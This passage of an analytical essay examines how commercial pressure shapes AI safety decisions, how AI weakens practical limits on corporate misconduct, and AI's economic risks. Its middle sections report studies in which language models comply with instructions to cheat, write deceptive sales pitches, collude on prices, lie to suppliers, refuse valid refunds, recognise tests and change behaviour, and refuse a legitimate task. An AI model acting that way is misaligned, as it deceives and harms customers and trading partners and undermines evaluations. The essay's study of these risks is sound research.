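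Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went somewhat further in November by announcing voluntary first steps towards the rules he was proposing, though he still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He also wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances.

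Amodei's essay also describes how competition for staff can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. If Amodei is right, scarce researchers have restrained frontier companies in a way that customers have not.

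The listing will be a better test than the prospectus. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's duty to the public. If they do, executives will see what caution costs in the share price every trading day, and outsiders can compare Anthropic's decisions before and after November 2026.

### Sorting the cases

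| Case | Verdict | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025 | Pressure, anticipated | OpenAI may never use the clause |
| OpenAI's conversion, October 2025 | Pressure from investors | It changed the company's structure, with no proven effect on a model |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Pressure | Unclear tests and impossible security also played a part |
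| Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon, February 2026 | Resistance | Anthropic may not have foreseen the cost |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Resistance | Customers would not have wanted the model either |
| Moonshot's training data, October 2026 | Resistance | The sacrifice was small |
| OpenAI's shorter safety reviews, by April 2025 | Cannot tell | Automation may explain the time saved |
| OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026 | Cannot tell | The two sides disagree about the reason |
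| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | Cannot tell | Warnings to investors are not conduct |

Companies have mostly yielded to commercial pressure in their rules about the future and resisted it in decisions about a particular model or customer. One explanation is that keeping a promise to pause could lose a company its whole position in the industry, while cancelling a release sets it back by weeks. If that is right, frontier companies will keep fixing faults they can see when the fix would set them back only a little, and will be least reliable when a precaution would put them behind for good.

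The sample is also biased in two directions. Companies publicise their own restraint and rarely announce that they skipped a test, which makes them look more careful than they are. Leaks and newspaper investigations make them look less careful, because people rarely leak evidence of restraint. Counting the verdicts therefore can't show that companies give in to pressure half the time. The verdicts do rule out the two simplest views, that competition has no effect on safety policy and that no company will ever hold back while its rivals continue.

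## Finding which limits on reckless business AI removes

Millions of businesses besides frontier companies feel pressure from rivals and investors, and practical limits as well as the law have helped keep them from acting on it recklessly. A company that wanted to cheat its customers had to find people willing to do it, pay them, and wait while they did the work. The third link of the commercial argument is that AI weakens these practical limits.

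### What used to hold a company back

Surveillance is the clearest example. Monitoring every phone call once meant paying people to listen to them all, but AI can now do most of that work cheaply. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, SE Gyges (2026) dismisses the risk of rogue AI but calls AI companies "reasonably dangerous", partly because of what they can sell to governments.

A rough estimate shows how much less it could cost to monitor phone calls with AI than with people. Suppose a phone company has a million customers who each spend ten minutes a day on calls. Listening to every call would take about 167,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21,000 people. At $20 an hour, their wages would be $3.3 million a day. As text, the same calls contain roughly two billion tokens. An AI system could read them all for $260 at $0.13 per million tokens, the average price that businesses pay for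 open models. Transcribing the calls would add a good deal to that, but the total would still be a small fraction of the wages.

Laws against eavesdropping still apply, but AI has removed another protection, which was that listening to everyone cost too much. Without AI, the scheme would also have needed 21,000 listeners, any of whom could have exposed it.

At least five practical limits worked in ways like this:

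| Practical limit | How it restrained a company | How AI weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Each extra victim took more paid hours | An extra conversation costs very little |
| Staff who might refuse or report | A large scheme needed many people's consent and silence | One model does the work of many people, and few others need to know |
| Scarce expertise | Few people had the skill, and they had careers to protect | A general-purpose model supplies some of the skill on request |
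| Time | A slow scheme gave customers, reporters and officials time to notice | Software acts within seconds and can change its approach just as fast |
| Difficulty of tailoring | An advertiser had to tell everyone the same story, which anyone could check | Each customer can get a different pitch that nobody else sees |

The wage limit mattered most for harms that bring in little money per victim. If a misleading phone call costs $5 in wages and earns $2 on average, no company will make it for profit. If AI lowers the cost to five cents, a company that makes a million calls could profit by almost $2 million.

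Expertise is still scarce in many jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Setting prices seems to be easier. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4, an older model, set prices for a simulated monopoly after being told in everyday language to maximise profit. Within 100 rounds, it was almost always earning about 99% of the highest possible profit. An analyst therefore has to check job by job whether scarce expertise is still a limit.

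### Staff who might refuse

Even a rich company couldn't be sure of its employees' silence. Suppose each person who knows about a fraud has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If AI does most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to about 6%.

Employees can also refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people ask for more cheating when a machine will do it, and whether the machine complies. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. Each point reported paid one cent, so they could earn more by lying. Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it for them.

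| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing an exact rule for the program | About 75% |
| By choosing example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar figures. People were less honest when their instructions could be vague, presumably because someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state a lie explicitly. The dial may exaggerate the difference, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. The result matters for business, where "maximise profit" is an ordinary instruction.

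Another 390 people wrote instructions in plain English for both a human agent and a language model, and asked the two for about the same amount of cheating. In this die task and a later one about evading tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

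The dishonesty came from the people instructing these models, which did as they were told. By the sorting test, better alignment with the user's wishes would not have prevented any of it.

Developers can try to make models refuse to cheat, and Köbis and colleagues tested several warnings meant to do this on four models. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour, but the other three still mostly cheated. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting the die rolls, but it came at the end of the user's own instructions, and a company that wants to cheat is unlikely to add it.

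Newer models may refuse more often, but a company can choose among many suppliers. When Fish and colleagues tested Claude 2.1 on their pricing task, it refused to continue in two of three runs, even though the task was legitimate. They used GPT-4 for their main experiment because it had performed best. A company could likewise try several models until it finds one that will help with a fraud, or modify an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses.

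Still, a model's refusal could limit a company more than an employee's. If one salesperson objects, the company can hire another, but a model that reliably refuses does so for every company that uses it. A few developers could therefore restrain thousands of businesses if competing developers' models also refused. Otherwise, developers would be under pressure to loosen the refusals to keep their customers.

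The stakes in these experiments were tiny. The largest possible bonus in the die task was 60 cents, and nobody risked a job or a prison sentence. Larger rewards might tempt more people, while real penalties would deter some of them. Other research has found that behaviour in the die task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, but the exact percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to companies.

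Delegation doesn't always make behaviour worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people could secretly hand their decisions to a language model and often did, yet average payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people delegated in a game about avoiding a shared loss. The danger that Köbis and colleagues identified is probably greatest where people profit from lying and can give instructions that don't mention it.

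### Fitting the deception to the customer

A false advertisement reaches competitors, reporters and inspectors as well as customers. A lie told privately to one customer is harder to catch, but telling it used to take up a salesperson's time. AI saves most of that time, and it may lie without the company asking it to.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for customers, votes and attention. In the sales experiment, a model wrote pairs of pitches for 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon. Another language model played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on each pair and chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitches. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o checked the output for harmful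 content, and people checked a sample of its judgments.

El and Zou never rewarded lying as such, and they had told the models to stay truthful. The table shows how often harmful content appeared before and after the version of training that included comments:

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
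| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, but usually from a low level. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The Llama model with the 14.0% rise won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained model and produced about three more misleading pitches per thousand. At that rate, a company that sends a million pitches would still mislead roughly 3,200 more customers.

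The results don't show that lying wins customers. Training barely improved Qwen's sales, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57%, depending on the method. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. Real people who compared pairs of Llama's pitches for El and Zou preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So training made the pitches more appealing, but the false claims may have been a side effect.

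This experiment overlaps with misalignment, because the models made false claims despite instructions to be truthful. It also shows how commercial pressure could cause it. A company that trains its sales model only on what customers buy might get a dishonest model without intending to.

### Raising prices without a meeting

Competitors who wanted to keep prices high usually had to reach an understanding, which took time and trust and created witnesses. Fish and colleagues tested whether pricing agents could keep prices high without any agreement.

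In their experiment, two separate GPT-4 agents set prices for two simulated companies that sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both companies' prices and its own company's sales and profit, but the agents couldn't exchange messages. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that they should cooperate. Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each, and prices ended up above the competitive level under both. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

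Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war. When one agent lowered its price, the other tended to respond with lower prices for several rounds. To test whether concern about price wars was keeping prices up, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

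They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Each unit cost about 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47 and a monopolist would have charged 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average, 22% more than the competitive price. Older pricing algorithms could also learn to keep prices high, but only after long and expensive training, whereas language models can do so without that delay.

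A simulated market with two sellers is very different from a real one, where new competitors can enter and customers can negotiate. The high prices also might not last. When Fish and colleagues gave the undercutting instructions to only one of the two agents, that agent earned more than its rival. Companies that noticed this might change their instructions and bring prices down again.

The case falls between obedience and misalignment. The agents pursued profit as instructed, but a merchant who never wanted to collude could end up doing something very similar. Fish and colleagues point out that every merchant in such a market might be acting in good faith. They also quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

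### Agents told only to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a model a small business to run in *Vending-Bench 2*. The model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has a year to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and answer complaints. Andon Labs tells it that only its final bank balance counts. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

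Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September:

| Model | Average balance when running alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
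| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Some of the lies took effort. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, its supplier refused a discount, and Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that the discounted price was the first supplier's real price. The new supplier matched it.

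TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. In one game it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. The models could report problems to management, but got only an automatic reply saying that someone might or might not act on the report.

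GPT-6 Astra didn't lie and still made the most money, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 in the Arena even after paying $655 in refunds. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and made less money. These results cover only a few models, with a few runs of each, so they can't show whether misconduct is generally profitable.

Losing money may make AI agents behave worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. It found that the pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose, and that the available ways to recover were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. If the same happens in real companies, commercial pressure could affect how agents behave without a manager passing it on.

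A reason to be cautious about all these simulations is that the models may know nobody will get hurt. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated.

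In the latest result, the model was timid rather than reckless. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, relays Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that complaints were exam questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. Knowing about the test may therefore make one model reckless and another timid, and neither result shows how the model would run a real shop.

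Whether the lies to suppliers count as misalignment depends on whose intentions matter. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. The lies don't fit that description, because they served the user's goal. But they did go against the developer's intentions, because Anthropic doesn't want Claude to lie. A real owner who gave such an order might be horrified by the lies, or quietly pleased. Like the profit dial in the die experiment, the instruction lets the owner benefit from dishonesty without asking for it.

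### Records and cheaper audits

AI also makes dishonesty easier to investigate. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A year of Vending-Bench produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs could read the models' reasoning as well as their emails, so it could count a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up. Investigators can rarely establish this about a human salesperson.

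An AI auditor could also check two billion tokens of sales conversations for $260, the same as it would cost to read the phone calls. El and Zou had a model check pitches for misrepresentation, which would once have taken a large staff. In principle, a regulator could therefore inspect every conversation instead of a small sample.

But companies control their own records. They can delete them or refuse access, and they may not look at them even when they have the tools. OpenAI, for example, had monitoring software that it wasn't using before the Hugging Face breach. Records also prove less than they seem to when management's orders were vague. They may show that an agent lied to 10,000 people, but that management only told it to increase sales. And a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it acted, so Fish and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the agents'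 plans.

Cheap auditing can therefore replace some of the lost limits, but only if someone with a reason to investigate has the right to see the company's records. The old limits did not depend on anyone investigating, because a company had to pay its staff and get their consent.

### A checklist, applied to online retail

An analyst can look for lost limits in an industry by asking six questions about each harmful practice:

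1. Would the practice bring in money if it cost nothing to carry out?
2. What restrained companies before AI: the law, customers or a practical limit?
3. Did that limit restrain large companies, or only those that couldn't afford the staff?
4. Can AI now do the work well enough, and at what price?
5. How many employees still have to approve the practice or would see it happening?
6. Who outside the company can read the records?

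AI has removed a limit on reckless business if that limit used to restrain companies, AI can now get around it, and nobody else can stop the practice. Online retail is a useful case because shops already use a lot of software, so an analyst has to separate what AI agents change from what older programs changed.

| Harmful practice | What restrained it | Effect of newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping prices high alongside rivals | The time and trust needed to reach an understanding | Moderate: older software already reacted to rivals' prices, but language models need no long training |
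| Putting worse products at the top of search results | Shoppers who might leave | Small: ranking algorithms could already do this |
| Refusing valid refunds | Employees who read complaints and might object | Large, if an agent decides alone |
| Misdescribing products to individual shoppers | A public description that anyone could check | Large, if shoppers rely on private chats |
| Manipulating shoppers' own AI agents | Little, because few such agents existed | A new opportunity, not a lost limit |

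Pricing shows why the second and third questions matter. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), research from 2016 found that automatic repricing was widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the old limit had gone before language models arrived. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing, but successful companies may be more likely to adopt it.

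AI agents change little in the case of search results. The Conversation reports that Amazon's advertising sales grew by 27% in a year, compared with 9% for its online sales, according to figures published for the end of 2023. If advertising was making shoppers' results worse, a company with market power was able to do that with an older algorithm.

Manipulating AI shopping agents is new. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI agents. The strategies complemented one another and harmed customers, without any agreement between the platforms and sellers. A shopper who sends an agent to find the best deal might never discover that the agent was easy to steer.

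Refunds are the best place to start checking. The sums are small, so most customers won't sue, but before AI agents handled claims, an employee had to read each complaint and could take the customer's side. An analyst should ask a retailer what share of refused claims no employee reads, and compare the refusal rate before and after it introduced the agent. If the rate has risen sharply while the products and refund policy have stayed the same, the analyst should read the agent's instructions next.

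## Tracing the harm to prosperity

When an AI wrongly refuses a refund, one shopper loses a few dollars. AI would make the public as a whole poorer only if it reduced people's pay, wiped out savings and jobs in a crash, or raised the price of things most people buy.

Workers lose pay if AI works well enough to replace them, whereas a crash is most likely if AI disappoints its investors. News that models are improving therefore makes lost pay more likely and a crash, on the whole, less likely. Duncan Weldon recalls in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) that investors long feared AI would not work as well as hoped. Early in 2026 they feared it worked so well that it would ruin software companies, and by September they feared mainly that AI shares were overpriced.

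Both harms could also happen together. If AI replaces workers and competition then pushes the price of AI down to its running cost, workers lose wages, investors lose money and customers get the benefit.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers. Automation then raises output to 130.

| | Output | Workers' pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
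| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| After, if pay rises a little | 130 | 65 | 50% |
| After, if pay falls | 130 | 52 | 40% |

The labour share falls in both cases, but workers are poorer only if it drops below 46% (60 divided by 130). A falling share shows that owners gained more than workers, who may not have lost anything.

Pay is more likely to rise if technology creates new tasks that people do best, and more likely to fall if it mostly takes over existing ones. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, describes why AI agents might mostly take over existing tasks. In some occupations they are near-perfect substitutes for workers, and as they rapidly get cheaper, companies use so many more of them that capital's share of income rises.

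The share of American income that goes to workers reached a record low in 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), the year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income. A narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts it at 63.9% in early 2000.

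Justin Wolfers, the economist who writes Platypus Economics, calculates that one percentage point of national income is worth nearly $2,000 a year per American worker. When that point moves from wages to capital income, most of it goes to the richest 1% of families, who receive more than half of capital income but about a tenth of labour income.

The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives a simple formula:

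change in labour share = growth in average pay − inflation − productivity growth

Nonfarm business productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The labour share fell by 1.6% over the same year (FRED, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). Pay after inflation must therefore have grown by about 0.5%, so workers received roughly a quarter of the productivity gain.

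### What else could explain the fall

AI can't have caused most of the decline since 2000, because most of it came too early. On a broader measure that Haver Analytics uses, the labour share fell by about eight points between 2000 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes much-studied drops in the 2000s and another sharp fall after the COVID pandemic. Economists have several other explanations:

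- *Tax.* Some business owners pay less tax if they report their earnings as profit instead of wages. Wolfers and Bernstein both cite research that attributes about a third of the measured decline to changes of this kind.
- *Large companies.* In manufacturing and retail, big automated firms took business from smaller ones that used more labour. The overall share can fall in this way even if no firm changes how it treats its staff.
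- *Bargaining power.* Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) points out that workers' position has weakened markedly since the pandemic, when employers were scrambling for staff.
- *Inflation.* Bernstein notes that war had pushed prices up faster than wages in 2026.
- *Wear and tear.* The usual measure counts money that companies need to replace old equipment as income. Wolfers gets a labour share of 54% with that money included and 64.3% without it, though both are historically low.

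The last point may matter more as companies buy more AI chips, which go out of date quickly. Replacing them lowers the usual measure of the labour share without giving owners more to spend.

AI could also work through some of these causes. Wolfers observes that globalisation weakened workers even where no factory moved, because employers could threaten to move. A manager who can credibly threaten to replace staff with software has the same advantage, and its effect would not show up in layoff counts.

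Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, objects that money that doesn't go to wages doesn't necessarily go to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, American wages and salaries rose by 68%, while dividends and interest payments rose by 52%. Some tax receipts grew faster than wages, as did rental income, which includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Profits also grew faster, mainly because of a large rise in the profits that companies kept to reinvest. Long is right that shareholders haven't received most of the gain in cash, but retained profits belong to them and tend to raise the value of their shares.

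Direct evidence of AI's effect on jobs is still mixed. Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that layoffs have remained uncommon and that companies mostly respond to AI by retraining staff. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes data on 4.6 million workers showing that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year. This decline has little effect on total employment because the group is small. Economists also disagree about which jobs are exposed. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the jobs people most often call at risk.

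### What economists forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid-progress scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They gave a further 47% to a moderate scenario in which AI completes five-day coding tasks and runs research laboratories with some supervision.

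| Economists' forecast for the United States in 2050 | On their current expectations | With rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Size of the economy | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Adults working or seeking work | 58% | 55% |

That last figure was 62.6% in 2025. The economists attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. In the same scenario, they expect the richest tenth of Americans to hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a level last reached in 1939.

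Even under this forecast, the public would not become poorer overall. Everyone outside the richest tenth would hold 25% of the wealth in 2030 and 20% in 2050. If total wealth grows with the economy at 3.5% a year, it would double over those 20 years, and this group would have about 60% more than it started with. But that is an average, and someone who loses a career at 50 and owns no shares gains little from a larger economy.

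The economists expected change to be slow because companies took decades to make good use of electricity and computers, and because power plants and data centres take years to build. They were also very unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 under rapid progress. The survey closed in February 2026, before many of the year's advances in AI, so 14% may now be too low. In July more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

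### How success could shrink the economy

The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has studied how automation could eventually hold back growth. A company that replaces a worker saves the whole wage but loses only a tiny part of that worker's spending, because most of it went to other companies. If every company does the same, they all lose customers.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report* (2026) simulates what it calls a demand bottleneck. Growth first rises above its usual 2% a year. As income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it, companies have less reason to invent and automate, and growth eventually falls below 2%. In another scenario, AI keeps improving itself, growth accelerates, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

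The bottleneck occurs only if owners spend and invest too little to make up for the lost customers. They might buy more services from people, and governments could tax their gains and spend the money. According to the BIS, the outcome also depends on how quickly competition reduces AI companies' margins and how fast their equipment becomes obsolete, both of which are uncertain. The simulation therefore shows that successful AI could lead to slow growth, but not how likely that is.

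### Why companies might knowingly overspend

The race models in an earlier section dealt with safety, but a similar contest can lead companies to waste money. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can spend either 10 or 45 on data centres. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally. If one outspends the other, it gets 90% of the market.

| Profit to this company | Rival spends 10 | Rival spends 45 |
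|---|---|---|
| This company spends 10 | 40 | 0 |
| This company spends 45 | 45 | 5 |

Each company does better by spending 45, whatever its rival does, so both spend 45 and make 5 each, when they could have made 40 each by being cautious. If the market then turns out to be worth only 50, each loses 20, whereas two cautious companies would have made 15 each.

In this example, companies that knew in advance that the market was worth 50 would spend 10. But suppose the company that falls behind also loses an existing business worth 30, as a search engine might if people switched to a rival's chatbot. If its rival spends 45, a company now loses 20 by matching it and 35 by holding back, so matching is rational even though it wastes money.

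The BIS thinks something like this may be happening. It notes a belief that only a few companies with superior technology will dominate, and warns that intense competition could lead companies to invest too much. The five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026. Their spending is growing faster than their earnings, and some are borrowing to pay for it.

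### How a loss would spread

A failed boom would hurt more than the AI companies' own shareholders, because circular deals pass losses on to other companies. For example, a chip maker might buy $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker would report $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer had paid for anything. If the AI company failed, the chip maker would lose its investment and a customer at the same time.

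Real deals are more complicated, but Amazon and Google likewise own shares in Anthropic and rent it computing power. Such deals can be sound when demand from outside customers is strong, and business spending on AI suggests that it is. The Bank for International Settlements objects that companies often disclose the terms poorly, and that a borrower might pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

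Index funds spread the loss to savers. *The illusion of diversification in an AI-obsessed market* (Atefi, 2026) cites a J.P. Morgan report that ten technology companies heavily exposed to AI data centres make up about 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index has about $40,000 in those ten companies. If they lost half their value and the other companies lost nothing, the saver would lose about $20,000.

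A crash would cost the rich the most in dollars, because they own most of the shares, and it could even make wealth less concentrated. The wider public would suffer mainly through lost jobs and scarce credit. Private lending funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, and many smaller companies borrow from the same kind of fund. The BIS warns that losses could lead lenders to stop lending to these companies, which create a large share of jobs.

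Investment also supports the economy directly. By some estimates that the BIS cites, AI-related investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. It adds to growth only while it is rising, so the boost would end even if investment merely levelled off.

### How worried to be about a crash

Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. The bank, quoted by Weldon, points out that investment peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP in earlier booms of this kind, so even much higher spending on AI would not be unusual.

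But earlier booms often ended badly. The BIS lists four that began with a real breakthrough and ended in a fall in investment and a recession: the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Goldman's comparison suggests that AI spending is not exceptionally large, but it doesn't show that the spending is safe.

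Other warnings concern share prices. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) found that the prices of risky assets had "again become stretched" and warned of an abrupt correction. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) covered the same report. Six months later, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) reported that the war had interrupted a rally in shares supported partly by technology companies' investment. The BIS found in June that prices had since recovered strongly. Warnings that prices are too high are little help in predicting when they will fall, and investors who sold in October 2025 might have missed large gains.

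Atefi reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, against a forecast of at most $3.6 trillion. Owners who accepted a lower return would need less, and a forecast of AI revenue four years ahead could be far too high or too low. Atefi sells financial advice, and so has some interest in investors being worried.

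In *Financing the AI boom*, a calmer assessment published by the BIS, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judge that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". But they add that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for earnings, and that share prices reflect far higher expectations than lenders seem to have. On this evidence a painful correction is quite plausible, but a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would also require heavy losses among banks and other lenders.

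### Scarce chips and dependence on suppliers

AI can also make people poorer by using up things that others need. For example, phones, computers and AI data centres all use memory chips, and new chip factories take years to build. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market research firm IDC. IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

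Buyers of cheap phones suffer most. Suppose memory costs $30 in a $150 phone and $60 in a $1,000 phone. If the price of memory doubles and the makers pass on the cost, the price of the cheap phone rises 20% and that of the expensive one only 6%. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 to reach buyers in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. A smaller share of cheap phones raises the average price even if no phone's price changes, so the 29% figure probably overstates the increase for any particular phone.

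This is crowding out, in which one group of buyers outbids another. It doesn't prove that memory makers are abusing market power, since prices rise in any shortage. High prices also encourage companies to build factories, and the memory market has often swung from shortage to glut. Market power would be a better explanation if the makers kept production low for years while earning very high profits.

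The BIS reports similar bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, and says demand for computing is already raising electricity prices. It adds that shortages can worsen overinvestment, because companies sign long contracts to secure supplies. If AI then disappoints, they must still pay for capacity they no longer need.

Dependence on AI suppliers could become more serious. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that AI is becoming an input to many other kinds of production. A few companies could therefore control a large part of the world's capacity for mental work. They could raise prices for businesses that had replaced staff with AI, or favour some customers over others. So far, competition from cheaper and open models has limited this danger.

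### Evidence to look for

These harms have different causes, so good news about one can be bad news about another. For example, fast-growing AI revenue would reassure lenders but might worry workers.

| Harm | When it is more likely | Evidence that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay | AI succeeds | Pay falls after inflation in jobs that AI can do, while output there rises |
| Too few customers | AI succeeds | Consumer spending weakens while productivity speeds up |
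| A crash | AI disappoints investors | AI revenue grows more slowly than the debt and rent it has to cover |
| Costly memory and electricity | Investment runs high, whether or not it pays off | Households pay more while data centres take a growing share of supply |
| Overcharging by AI companies | AI succeeds and few companies can supply it | The price of a given level of ability stops falling |

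### What would make the harm catastrophic

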